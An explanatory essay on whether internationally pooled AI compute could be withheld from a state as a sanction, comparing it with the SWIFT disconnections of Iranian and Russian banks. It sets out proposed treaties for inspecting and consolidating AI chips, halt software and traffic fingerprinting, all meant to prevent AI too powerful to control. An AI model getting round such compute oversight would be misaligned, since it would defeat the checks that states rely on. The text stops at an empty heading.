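# Denial of Shared AI Compute as a Sanctions Weapon

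## Background: shared AI compute and the theory of weaponized interdependence

Denial of shared AI compute means refusing or withdrawing access to jointly governed computing power to punish or coerce a state. AI compute is the specialised chips, and the processing time on them, that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence models. No international body controls enough of it today to use denial as a sanction, but researchers have recently drafted several schemes that would put most of the world's advanced AI chips under the supervision of more than one state, usually to prevent anyone from building an AI too powerful to control. Some of these schemes include an approval authority, a body or team of inspectors that must approve certain jobs before they run. Such an authority could also reject harmless jobs because of who submitted them. Governments did something similar in finance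 when they pushed SWIFT, the network that carries payment instructions between banks, to disconnect banks in Iran and Russia.

### Compute, and the case for supervising chips

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms and compute. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, single out compute because data and algorithms are easy to copy and share, while chips are physical objects that somebody has to make, ship, house and power. The chips are used for training and inference. In training, software runs a large body of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, until it performs well. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. A single training or inference job is called a workload. A developer pays for training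 once per model, while the cost of inference grows with the number of users.

Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. They measure hardware capacity in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the speed of an H100, an AI chip from the American company Nvidia, which is rated at 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format. At half that speed, one H100 would take about 64 years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, sixteen would take four years, and a thousand would take a little over three weeks. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP is no longer large, since about 30 models had exceeded ten times that figure by 2025. Regulators take an interest in chips because a developer needs thousands of them working together to train a model near the frontier within months.

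AI chips are easy to count, and thousands of them are hard to hide because they fill large buildings and draw a great deal of power. Few companies control the supply. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines TSMC needs. Sastry and colleagues also identify excludability, the property that matters most for sanctions. A government can deny someone access to a machine, but it can hardly take back an algorithm once it has spread.

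Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turned this reasoning into a full treaty text. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft forbids training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires prior approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and leaves smaller runs unrestricted. To make the limits enforceable, states would move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, into declared and monitored facilities, a step called consolidation. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V*, a commentary on a version of the same treaty, explains that consolidation lets inspectors watch how owners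 use the chips or confirm that they have switched them off. The threshold is 16 because, by the arithmetic above, a forbidden run on a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would take about four years.

Denying compute becomes less effective over time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls compute "a convenient node for governance" but warns that better algorithms may sharply reduce the amount that dangerous AI requires. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP now would take about 4 × 10²² in three years. They propose restricting the research that produces such savings. Without those restrictions, supervisors would have to keep lowering the compute thresholds, and an approval authority would have to rule on a growing share of ordinary work.

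### Who would hold the chips

"Pooled compute" means any AI compute whose use several states govern jointly, wherever the chips are located. The proposals describe three arrangements, which offer quite different opportunities to cut someone off.

Under home inspection, as in the MIRI draft, chips stay on their owner's territory and outsiders check what happens to them. The checks can be quite low-tech. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and put up security cameras to make sure that none leave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds satellite images and the records of companies that supply data centres with other specialised parts. An earlier proposal, *Keep the Future Human* (2023), would give oversight to a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy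 Agency, the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate.

Plan A is a more recent version of home inspection. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that it comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group that wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a sympathetic Astral Codex Ten post, data centres would register and submit to inspection, and their chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt them at any time. Each country would regulate its own companies and the others would verify the results, with no single global regulator. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with one of the plan's authors, puts about 99% of AI-relevant compute in large data centres that states could declare.

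A joint facility houses chips in a place that no single participant controls. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) makes the clearest proposal, a modest one. It suggests one data centre that rival states have all verified, where they could run privacy-preserving checks on activity elsewhere, alongside special verification hardware in ordinary data centres. One element of Plan A falls between home inspection and a joint facility, because some new data centres would belong to one country but stand in a third country. American ones would be in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that if the deal collapsed, each side could destroy the other's newest machines without starting a world war.

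A joint development project goes further, since the partners would build AI together. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, want the two rivals to back a single laboratory. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the United States and its allies pool funds for training infrastructure. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, address what they call bridge powers, mid-sized economies with considerable AI talent and hardware but no realistic chance of reaching the frontier alone. They point to European machines such as Germany's Jupiter, with 24,000 processors, and to five planned "gigafactories" of more than 100,000 chips each. One of their main reasons for pooling is to protect against denial, because they argue that a state relying on American or Chinese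 models has to live with the possibility that the supplier will degrade or end the service.

None of these arrangements governs even a noticeable part of the world's compute. Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of global capacity at about 75%, with China at 15% and the European Union at 5%. Carnegie Endowment (2026) likewise places almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters on American soil as of May 2025, and says companies and national governments are paying for the build-out. Diplomacy is at a much earlier stage. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the two countries' leaders agreed in November that humans should stay in charge of major military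 decisions involving AI, though neither side explained how that would work. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, notes that over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called in July 2026 for their government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not yet exist.

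### Farrell and Newman's theory

*Weaponized Interdependence*, published in *International Security* in 2019 by the political scientists Farrell and Newman, is the standard account of how shared infrastructure becomes a weapon. Farrell and Newman argued that economic networks concentrate power and leave some states more vulnerable than others, which makes coercion more useful. Liberal scholars such as Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye had been more hopeful, holding that these networks spread power and make states vulnerable to one another in roughly equal measure, so that coercion becomes less useful.

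The theory of weaponized interdependence starts with how networks grow. A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. New nodes tend to connect to those that already have many ties. Many services also become more useful as more people use them, and the operators of the busiest nodes learn more from their traffic, which helps them attract still more. Over time, a few hubs end up with far more ties than other nodes. Displacing a hub is hard because a challenger needs a better service and also has to persuade many users to move at about the same time.

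SWIFT is Farrell and Newman's main example. In the early 1970s the American bank that later became Citibank was building its own messaging system. Its competitors worried about becoming dependent on it, so a group of European and American banks set up SWIFT as a cooperative in 1973. In 1977, the year of its first message, about 500 firms in 22 countries used SWIFT. In 1997 the European Commission ruled that SWIFT held a monopoly and had to open itself to more institutions, which sped up its growth and made more institutions dependent on it. By 2016 it linked some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year. The founders wanted cheaper transactions, and Farrell and Newman stress that such networks "were not constructed as tools of statecraft".

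The hub, however, has to be somewhere, and this is where states come in. Farrell and Newman set two conditions for turning a hub into a weapon:

- The state must have physical or legal jurisdiction over the hub. Hubs cluster in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, so few states qualify. If several states share jurisdiction, they have to act together.
- The state must have suitable domestic institutions, meaning laws and agencies that can compel the hub's operator to obey. Privacy law, a weak regulator or resistance from powerful companies can leave a government sitting next to a hub that it cannot use.

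A state that meets both conditions can exploit either or both of two effects. The panopticon effect is the intelligence a state gains by watching what passes through the hub. It is named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people could observe everyone else. The chokepoint effect is the power to limit or penalise others' use of the hub, or to cut them off entirely. Neither effect is new. Before the First World War, Britain learned a great deal from London's place at the centre of trade, finance and insurance, and it planned to use its near-monopoly of communications infrastructure to disrupt its enemies' economies.

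Comparing finance with the internet shows why the theory's conditions matter. The United States and its allies had both jurisdiction over financial messaging and the necessary laws, so they could watch and also exclude, provided they agreed among themselves. Much of the world's internet traffic also ran through American hubs, and American agencies could oblige companies to hand over information. But no American institution could order the companies to shut another country out of the network, so the United States had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. Two detailed histories are a limited test, and Farrell and Newman call theirs only a "plausibility probe". Still, their account predicts this difference between finance and the internet, which market size alone would not.

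Farrell and Newman (2019) also doubted that control of a hub gives a state lasting power. In *Introducing a New Paper on ‘Weaponized Interdependence’*, they warned that a state that overuses this control pushes others to build routes around the hub.

### How well the theory fits pooled compute

Pooled compute fits the two effects very closely. Governments discovered that SWIFT, a commercial service, could be used to gather intelligence and exert pressure. With pooled compute, the designers would build in both powers from the start, since an authority cannot judge a training run without inspecting it and cannot enforce its judgement without the power to refuse. Under the MIRI draft, officials may read a run's code and data, and inspectors from either the United States or China may withhold consent. The code and data would arguably reveal more than payment messages do, because they show what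 capabilities a state is trying to develop and not just who paid whom.

Engineers may be able to reduce the panopticon effect. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a method in which the inspecting side records a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of all traffic in and out of a data centre. The operator can later show that its declared workloads account for that traffic, which rules out undeclared ones. The method does not determine which workloads are acceptable or change who has the power to refuse service.

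The word "panopticon" also appears in the debate over Plan A, whose critics complained that registering chips would create a global surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replied that the rules resemble those the United States applies to factories and pharmacies that handle addictive medicines. This reply is fairly persuasive about the freedom of ordinary people, because the rules would mostly apply to chip factories and data centres. It does little to reassure a government worried about what a rival's inspectors will learn, or about the halt software, which gives two named states what Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect.

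The jurisdiction condition fits less neatly, and how well it fits depends on where the chips are. Under home inspection, the state that wants to run a workload also controls the building and the power supply. The authority can restrain that state only through a treaty obligation and any penalties for breaking it, so a determined state could run the job without consent and accept the consequences, unless halt software in the chips prevented it. In a joint facility, physical control passes to the host state, whose territory and law the facility is under. The host's position would resemble Belgium's with SWIFT, which has its headquarters near Brussels. The authority's voting rules would take over much of the role of domestic institutions. If one member can block consent alone, it has a chokepoint without needing any domestic law.

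The largest difference is in how the hubs originate. SWIFT became a hub through decades of use, while few people thought of it as a weapon. A treaty would create the compute hub on a known date, after SWIFT's use as a weapon had become widely known. States would therefore see the danger before they joined and could bargain over it, which the banks of the 1970s had no reason to do. States would also have a different reason to stay. Banks stay with SWIFT because other banks use it, but a training run gains nothing from other runs on the same pool, so states would stay because of restrictions on non-members. In the MIRI draft, only members may own or operate the relevant chips, under supervision, and *Keep the Future Human* would have members restrict exports of high-end hardware to everyone else. These restrictions may be harder to leave behind than SWIFT's network for as long as the powerful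 members enforce them, but they could collapse quickly if those members fell out.

A hub might also emerge in stages. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes how data centres abroad could first install security hardware to satisfy American export controls, and an international body could later use the same hardware to verify that nobody starts a training run above some FLOP threshold without its approval. This path looks much more like SWIFT's history than a treaty signing does, because the equipment would already be in place when the body gained the power to approve training runs.

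Pooling has to be compared with present conditions, in which a chokepoint already exists without a treaty. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) observes that almost every state other than the United States and China gets frontier AI through cloud services and APIs, so its access depends on foreign companies and the governments that regulate them. Such a state could be better off under an authority that requires several governments to agree before anyone loses access. China has substantial compute on its own soil, so the same authority could create a new vulnerability for it.

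In one respect, pooling could make compute denial more powerful against nearly every state, because an approval authority's control extends to chips that the state has already bought and installed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that chokepoint power depends on inventories, switching costs and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as on market share. A state with a large stock of chips can therefore withstand an export ban for a while, since the ban stops only future deliveries.

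### Political denial and safety refusal

Whether a refusal counts as abuse depends on the reason for it. A safety refusal means turning down a workload because of what the workload would do. Political denial means refusing or withdrawing compute because of which state asks, in order to punish or coerce that state.

Suppose a member state applies to train a model that reads X-rays, at 5 × 10²² FLOP, under rules like those of the MIRI draft. The inspectors find that the code also develops a way to spread training across many small clusters, which would help people escape monitoring and which the draft restricts. If they reject the application, that is a safety refusal, because they would reject any applicant with the same code. If the code contained nothing of the kind and the authority refused because the applicant had seized a neighbour's island, the refusal would be political denial, even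 if the state deserved a penalty for the seizure.

In the mixed case, a safety ground serves as a pretext. The X-ray model was trained on hospital records, and the applicant's privacy law allows inspectors to see only part of them. The MIRI draft lets the authority refuse an application when access to data is insufficient, so the inspectors can refuse without breaking the rules. But a year earlier they accepted the same partial access from an ally. Better monitoring technology would not remove this discretion. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* argues that under Plan A somebody still has to decide whether an anomaly in the compute records is an accounting error or part of a covert project, and whether a developer's argument that its system is safe holds up.

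To distinguish a safety refusal from political denial, it helps to ask whether another state with the same workload would have received the same answer, and what would lift the refusal. A safety refusal should end when the applicant changes the workload, for example by removing the offending code, whereas political denial ends when the state changes its behaviour elsewhere, such as on the island.

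Neither test is fully reliable, because a state's identity is sometimes evidence of danger. An authority has good reason to scrutinize more closely a state it once caught hiding chips, and even to refuse it a workload that others would be allowed. Penalties for breaking the agreement are also hard to classify, because they single out one state and are meant to hurt it, yet the agreement would be hard to enforce without them. A refusal counts as safety enforcement if it responds to a proven breach of the compute rules and ends when the breach does. But a government that wants to coerce another has a strong incentive to accuse it of breaking the rules, and a single decision will rarely show whether the accusation is honest. Outsiders would need to compare a series of decisions, and the reasons for them, on similar workloads from friendly and unfriendly states.

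## How Iranian and Russian banks were cut off from SWIFT

Since 2004, governments and campaigners have asked SWIFT to exclude banks from Myanmar, Iran, Israel, Russia, Belarus and North Korea. SWIFT refused some requests, complied with others, and usually gave a reason, so outsiders can study its decisions. Iran and Russia are the most useful cases for anyone designing a compute pool. European law required SWIFT to disconnect Iranian and Russian banks, and in 2018 SWIFT also suspended Iranian banks that European law allowed it to serve.

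### What SWIFT carries, and who controls it

SWIFT carries payment messages between banks but doesn't hold or move the money, so it has no funds to freeze. Suppose an importer in Tehran owes €100,000 to a machine maker in Hamburg. The importer's bank cannot pay directly through Germany's domestic payment system, so it keeps euros in an account at a German bank, known as its correspondent. It sends the correspondent a message in a standard format, asking it to pay the machine maker's bank €100,000 from that account. SWIFT delivers the message and verifies the sender, and the German banks then settle the payment between themselves.

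A government can try to stop this payment by freezing the Iranian bank's assets, which makes it illegal for the German correspondent to carry out the instruction. It can also order SWIFT to disconnect the Iranian bank, so that the instruction never arrives over the network. A disconnected bank could still send instructions by e-mail or telephone if its correspondent were willing to act on them, but this is slow and risky. Under telex, the system SWIFT replaced, one transaction often took more than ten messages. A bank with frozen assets gains little from staying connected. Governments have usually imposed both measures on the same banks, which makes it hard to tell how much harm disconnection does by itself.

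SWIFT belongs to its users. According to SWIFT, about 2,400 of them hold its shares and elect its 25 directors, who come from banks around the world. It is incorporated in Belgium, so it must follow Belgian and EU law. The National Bank of Belgium leads its oversight, working with the European Central Bank and the other central banks of the G-10, a group of rich countries. They mainly check that the network is secure and will keep running.

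In 2012 SWIFT's overseers set up a wider forum that includes the central banks of China, India, Turkey and Russia. Its members exchange information about oversight but have no vote on who may use the network. Russia's membership did not prevent Russian banks from being cut off a decade later.

SWIFT calls itself neutral and says that only governments can decide on sanctions. When governments disagree, it follows EU law because it is a Belgian company. At least until 2018, this rule was predictable enough that a bank in Tehran or Moscow could work out which government had the power to disconnect it.

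### Iran, 2012: from a campaign to a disconnection

The demand to exclude Iranian banks started with United Against Nuclear Iran, a private campaign group. Prominent American policymakers, led by the ambassadors Richard Holbrooke and Dennis Ross, had founded it in the 2000s to increase pressure on the Iranian government. Farrell and Newman recount that the group singled out SWIFT, whose 2010 annual report counted 19 Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions among its users. In a letter to SWIFT on 30 January 2012, the group argued that Iran used the network to pay for nuclear weapons work, terrorism and domestic repression.

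Three days later the US Senate Banking Committee approved a new Iran sanctions bill, which it presented as a way to make Iran's leaders abandon their nuclear programme (Senate Banking Committee, 2012). Under the provision most important for SWIFT, the United States would sanction the banks whose officers sat on SWIFT's board if SWIFT kept processing Iranian transactions (JTA, *Senate bill would target Iranian bank transactions*). Congress had no direct authority over the membership of SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative, but large international banks governed it, and such banks can hardly do without access to dollars. The next day SWIFT announced that it was working with American and European officials on the matter, International Business Times reported.

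On 15 March 2012, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision 2012/152/CFSP* (2012) added one paragraph to the EU's existing sanctions on Iran, prohibiting anyone from supplying "specialised financial messaging services" to the people and entities already on its list. SWIFT (2012) announced the same day that it had no choice but to comply, and its chief executive, Lázaro Campos, called disconnection "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". The disconnection took effect at 16:00 GMT on 17 March. DW's *SWIFT cuts off Iranian banks* (2012) put the number of banks at about 30.

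The EU's prohibition covered only listed entities, so it did not cut every Iranian institution off from SWIFT. Iran had 44 SWIFT users in 2010, and some 30 disconnections would have left perhaps a third of them on the network, although the two counts may be based on different classifications of institutions. People still often describe the measure as Iran's removal from SWIFT. Mark Dubowitz, director of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American group that had campaigned for the measure, wrongly called Iran "the first country in history to be thrown out of SWIFT" in a press release from FDD (2012). *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021), an economic study, also incorrectly describes a "total disconnect" of Iranian financial institutions.

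Dubowitz (2018), in *SWIFT Sanctions*, credits American legislation with the disconnection, but the dates suggest that the threat of legislation was enough. In March 2012 the bill had passed only a Senate committee. House and Senate negotiators later agreed on a draft that did not target SWIFT's directors, according to the news report *House Senate negotiators push to wrap up Iran*. The listed banks were already off the network by then. Farrell and Newman doubt that either the EU or the United States could easily have done this alone. They think the EU was too divided to act without American pressure, and that the United States would have struggled against determined European opposition because SWIFT is mainly in Europe.

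After Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in the 2015 deal, the EU removed many of the banks from its sanctions list in January 2016, and SWIFT reconnected them. Banks still on the list stayed disconnected. Euromoney's *Banking* dates the reconnection to February 2016, four years after the banks were cut off. Farrell and Newman report that Iran's foreign minister, Javad Zarif, had made lifting the SWIFT ban a top priority in the nuclear talks, though the words they quote from him are about sanctions in general.

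This was political denial in the sense used above, because it ended when Iran changed its nuclear policy, not when the banks changed their messages. The campaigners had come closer to a safety argument when they claimed that the messages were used to pay for weapons work. But the EU banned every message from a listed bank, whether the payment was for centrifuge parts or wheat.

### Iran, 2018: pressure from a state that was not the host

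In May 2018 President Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear deal, and in November he restored American sanctions, including secondary sanctions, which penalise foreign companies for doing business with Iran. The EU stayed in the deal and kept the Iranian banks off its own sanctions list, so European law did not require SWIFT to disconnect them. The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, and it had tried to use the statute to stop SWIFT from complying, according to Reuters' *SWIFT Says Suspending Some Iranian Banks' Access to Messaging System* (2018). The American government had told SWIFT that it expected compliance and could otherwise sanction SWIFT itself. The threat had a legal basis in a 2012 law, which, as Dubowitz explains, lets the president sanction anyone who provides messaging services to Iran's central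 bank.

On 5 November, the day the sanctions returned, SWIFT suspended a number of Iranian banks. SWIFT called the step "regrettable" and attributed it to its mission to support the stability of the global financial system, according to Inquirer's *US sanctions* (2018). It did not cite American sanctions, but this is weak evidence about its motives, because admitting that it was obeying them might have meant confessing to a breach of the blocking statute. The timing and the explicit threat are stronger evidence, and Euromoney reports that most observers concluded SWIFT had complied with Washington.

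The 2018 suspension had a partial precedent. In 2017 Belgium stopped SWIFT from serving some North Korean banks that were under United Nations sanctions. A week later SWIFT disconnected the remaining North Korean banks, although neither Belgian nor EU law required it to. SWIFT said these banks no longer met its operating criteria but did not explain what they had done. It has since called the 2018 suspension "an isolated event" and leaves it out of its list of disconnections for sanctions purposes, which covers only 2012, 2022 and 2025.

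SWIFT has resisted other calls to exclude banks. In 2004, human rights groups asked it to exclude banks owned by Myanmar's military rulers, and it refused because no EU law restricted the banks' access. In 2014, it turned down pro-Palestinian groups who wanted Israeli banks removed. That year it also objected to a non-binding European Parliament resolution urging member states to exclude Russia over the annexation of Crimea. SWIFT did remain neutral in these cases, but none of those seeking the exclusions could punish it for refusing.

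In 2018 the United States could hurt SWIFT and its member banks with sanctions wherever SWIFT kept its servers. Earlier American leverage had depended on their location. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to obtain payment data from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its records in Virginia. European protests later led SWIFT to divide its network into two zones, so that traffic within the European zone stayed out of reach of American subpoenas. This protected the contents of messages, but it did not protect SWIFT or its member banks from sanctions. In 2020 the dollar accounted for 39% of the value of payments sent over SWIFT and 86% of the value of its trade-finance traffic.

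The 2018 suspension of Iranian banks may have been a weak test of SWIFT's independence. Beforehand, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had argued that disconnection would add only a little pressure on Iran, because American sanctions already deterred nearly all of SWIFT's users from dealing with the listed Iranian banks. If so, SWIFT gave up very little traffic by complying, while refusal could have endangered the whole network. An operator might resist for longer if its own members stood to lose a lot of business from an exclusion. Still, the Iranian banks lost access even though the law of SWIFT's host jurisdiction explicitly favoured them.

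### Russia, from 2022

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the EU used nearly the same wording as it had for Iran. *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345 of 1 March 2022* named seven banks: Bank Otkritie, Novikombank, Promsvyazbank, Bank Rossiya, Sovcombank, Vnesheconombank (VEB) and VTB. From 12 March, nobody under EU jurisdiction could provide them with financial messaging services. The ban also covered any company established in Russia that was more than half owned by a listed bank, but by its wording it did not cover subsidiaries that a listed bank had set up in other countries. The European Commission's *Specialised financial messaging services* (2023) warned providers not to help a listed bank through an arrangement that was legal only in appearance. The EU imposed a similar ban on several banks in Belarus.

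The seven banks included VTB, Russia's second-largest, but not Sberbank, the largest, or Gazprombank. LeapRate's *EU bans seven Russian banks from SWIFT* reported that the EU had exempted the banks that handled energy payments. The United States and Britain had pushed for a ban, while some European countries resisted because they depended on Russian energy. The compromise let Europe punish Russia and keep paying for its gas.

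The EU added Sberbank, Credit Bank of Moscow and Rosselkhozbank, an agricultural lender, to its messaging ban effective 14 June 2022. It added more banks in March and July 2025. The July regulation also widened the messaging ban into a transaction ban, which forbids EU companies from doing any business with the listed banks. As of August 2026, SWIFT's own chronology ended with the July 2025 additions and did not include the names or number of the banks added that year.

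So Russia was never removed from SWIFT either. Using customs records from 2016, the economists Jiao and Wei calculate in *Financial Sanctions and Russian Trade* that the ten banks covered by the 2022 ban had handled about a third of Russia's exports by value and just under a quarter of its imports. Other banks, many of them foreign, handled most of the rest.

### What happened to trade

Jiao and Wei have measured the effects of the Russian disconnections in the most detail. Their customs data cover individual shipments and, for 2016 and 2017, identify the bank that handled each payment. This lets them assign each Russian firm a main bank for each country it traded with. Nearly 90% of these firm-country pairs involved only one bank, and 91% kept the same main bank from the first half of 2016 to the first half of 2017. Jiao and Wei then use trade from January 2020 to December 2023 to test whether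 it fell more at firms whose main bank was later disconnected.

Their basic equation, in slightly simplified notation, is:

ln(trade) = α + δ + β₁ × SWIFT₁ + β₂ × SWIFT₂ + β₃ × West + error

α controls for the usual level of trade in a product between one bank's customers and a given country, allowing for the season. δ controls for changes common to all trade in that product with that country in a given month, including those caused by Western trade bans. SWIFT₁ equals one for banks in the March 2022 round once the ban applied, and zero otherwise. SWIFT₂ is defined the same way for the June round. West marks Western-owned banks in Russia after the invasion, many of which scaled down or left without any order from their governments. Because trade is in logarithms, a coefficient β corresponds to a proportional change of exp(β) − 1. For imports, β₁ is −0.175, a fall of 16%.

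| Change in trade value, relative to firms using other banks | March 2022 round | June 2022 round | Withdrawal of Western banks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All imports | −16% | −17% | −41% |
| Imports from Western countries | −24% | −37% | −49% |
| Imports from other countries | −8% | +6% | −27% |
| All exports | −5% | −9% | −15% |
| Exports to Western countries | −19% | −17% | −23% |
| Exports to other countries | about 0 | −7% | −13% |

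These effects are substantial but fall well short of halting trade. The largest come from Western banks leaving, which no government had ordered. Jiao and Wei attribute their departure to commercial caution, moral objections and pressure from shareholders and customers.

Most of the damage from disconnection came from firms that stopped trading altogether. Compared with firms at other banks, the number of importing firms fell by about 4% after the first round and 13% after the second. Firms that kept importing bought only about 4% and 1% less, respectively. This is plausibly because arranging payments through a new bank has a fixed cost that a small importer may not be able to justify.

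The effects also varied widely among Russia's trading partners. After the second round, exports to India by customers of the disconnected banks fell by 61%, while their exports to China showed no statistically significant change and their imports from China rose by about 9%. Jiao and Wei find that the disconnections did less harm where traders switched from dollars and euros to other currencies, especially the Chinese renminbi. They cite press reports that traders settled three-quarters of Russia's trade with China in renminbi in the first half of 2023.

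The percentages may overstate Russia's national losses because the method compares one group of Russian firms with another. Suppose a VTB customer stops importing German pumps and a competitor that banks elsewhere takes over the orders. Russia's total imports don't change, but the comparison records a fall at the first firm and a rise at the second. Jiao and Wei also convert these relative effects into dollars as if they were absolute ones. Added up across partners, their estimates put lost imports at roughly $26 billion a year from the two rounds of disconnection and $40 billion from the withdrawal of Western banks, but the true losses may well have been smaller.

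### Disconnection, asset freezes and oil embargoes

Nobody has isolated the effect of disconnection on Iran, and doing so with national statistics is close to impossible because several measures came within eleven weeks. President Obama signed sanctions on Iran's central bank on 31 December 2011, according to Insurance Journal's *Senate Bill on Iran Sanctions Targets Banks, Subsidiaries, Insurers* (2012). By early February, the EU had agreed on an embargo on Iranian oil and a new American order against Iran's financial sector had taken effect, according to Shearman & Sterling's *US and EU Amplify Sanctions Pressure on Iran* (2012). SWIFT disconnected the banks on 17 March. A fall in Iran's trade later in 2012 could be due to any of these measures or to the combination.

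The main studies therefore measure sanctions as a whole. *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* builds an index of their intensity from press reports, in which the disconnection and the other measures of the time appear as one large spike. *On the Effects of Sanctions on Trade and Welfare* uses a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from factors such as their size and distance, and attributes the shortfall to sanctions. It examines Iran in detail and finds effects that are significant but vary widely. INSM (2026) finds that sanctions greatly reduced Iran's integration into the world economy, especially after 2012. These results don't show how much of the damage a bank would have escaped by staying on SWIFT.

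The best direct evidence from Iran is an anecdote. *Western Sanctions on Iranian Banks Make Trade Harder* (Lipin, 2012) quotes Michael Tockuss, head of the German-Iranian Chamber of Commerce in Hamburg, two and a half weeks after the disconnection. He said Iranian customers owed hundreds of German exporters $4.7 billion for goods they had already received, and could no longer pay through their banks. The disconnection is a likely cause, because the buyers apparently wanted to pay and had been able to before. But Tockuss spoke for companies that wanted trade with Iran to continue, and the banks were also under other EU sanctions.

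For Russia, researchers can separate the effects of disconnection from those of trade bans fairly well. The June 2022 regulation that disconnected Sberbank also banned imports of Russian crude oil, but Jiao and Wei compare firms that trade the same product with the same country, so an oil embargo affects all the firms being compared. When they exclude all goods under Western trade restrictions, the first-round effect on imports drops from 16% to about 9%, while the second-round effect hardly changes. The effects on exports rise to 13% in the first round and 14% in the second.

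The effect of asset freezes is much harder to separate from that of disconnection. US Trade Monitor's *EU Imposes Measure to Remove 7 Russian Banks from SWIFT Network* (2022) notes that all seven banks in the first round were already on Western asset-freeze lists, which barred most business with them. According to Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/345 of 1 March 2022*, the EU chose banks that it or its partners had already sanctioned. Jiao and Wei's SWIFT sanction variable therefore marks banks that had their assets frozen and were disconnected within weeks of each other, and their main equation has no separate term for the freeze. They also observe that trade by Sberbank's customers began to fall before its disconnection and suggest that traders expected the ban, but other sanctions on Sberbank could produce the same pattern.

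To separate the effects of the two measures, researchers would need banks that had experienced only one of them. Trade with non-Western countries provides some indirect evidence. Banks in Turkey or India have no general duty to obey a European asset freeze, though they may fear American penalties, but a disconnected Russian bank cannot reach them over SWIFT. If disconnection alone did great harm, trade with these countries should have fallen sharply. Instead, it fell by at most 8% in either round, and imports rose slightly in the second. This suggests that disconnection alone had a modest effect on average, though India was a striking exception. It also fits the Atlantic Council's forecast for Iran in 2018. In July 2025, the EU prohibited all transactions with the listed banks, which probably made the messaging ban on them nearly redundant within Europe.

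### Four conditions for a cut-off

SWIFT had no rule of its own for punishing a country, so the legal authority had to come from outside. The EU could supply it because SWIFT's operator was a Belgian company. The EU already had lists of entities whose assets were frozen, and in 2012 it needed to add only one paragraph to have listed entities disconnected as well. *Constructing a global panopticon* (Heath, 2025) argues from SWIFT's history that a network becomes usable as a weapon through such legal groundwork, laid over decades and in many places. The refusal to cut off Myanmar's banks supports this view, at least where the network is used as a chokepoint. The EU and the United States had both sanctioned Myanmar's rulers, but no law covered financial messaging, and the banks kept their access.

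The sanctions also had to single out individual banks. SWIFT identifies every bank by its own code, so it can disconnect VTB and leave Gazprombank connected. Keeping Gazprombank connected mainly benefited Europe. EU sanctions need the consent of every member state, and governments that relied on Russian gas would have been much less likely to agree to a measure that stopped them from paying for it. If the EU's only option had been to disconnect every Russian bank, it would probably have considered that too costly.

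Disconnecting a bank from SWIFT matters only if the bank has no alternative. SWIFT had so fully replaced older systems that most countries had shut down their telex networks, and the payment systems that Russia and China had built as alternatives were still small in early 2022. Once traders could later settle in renminbi through Chinese channels, disconnection had little measured effect on Russia's trade with China.

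Agreement among the main powers made the cut-offs of 2012 and 2022 quick and legally simple. In March 2012 David Cohen, a senior US Treasury official, responded to SWIFT's announcement on the day it appeared (USIP 2012). In 2018 the powers disagreed, but the banks still lost access, so a single power can force a cut-off if the operator fears that power more than it trusts its host to protect it. Acting alone did have a drawback for the United States. Farrell and Newman report that American pressure led European politicians, including German foreign minister Heiko Maas, to discuss whether Europe needed its own payment channels.

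## Who could cut a state off from pooled compute

SWIFT could only disconnect a bank, but a compute pool gives others more ways to cut a state off. The approval authority could refuse the state's workloads, the other members could suspend it or shrink its quota, and a host state could order the operator to stop serving it. Someone could also disable its chips remotely, or a supplier could withhold chips, repairs or software. Some of these moves would look like sanctions, but others would look like slow paperwork, and the target would have trouble proving otherwise.

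### Refusing or delaying a workload

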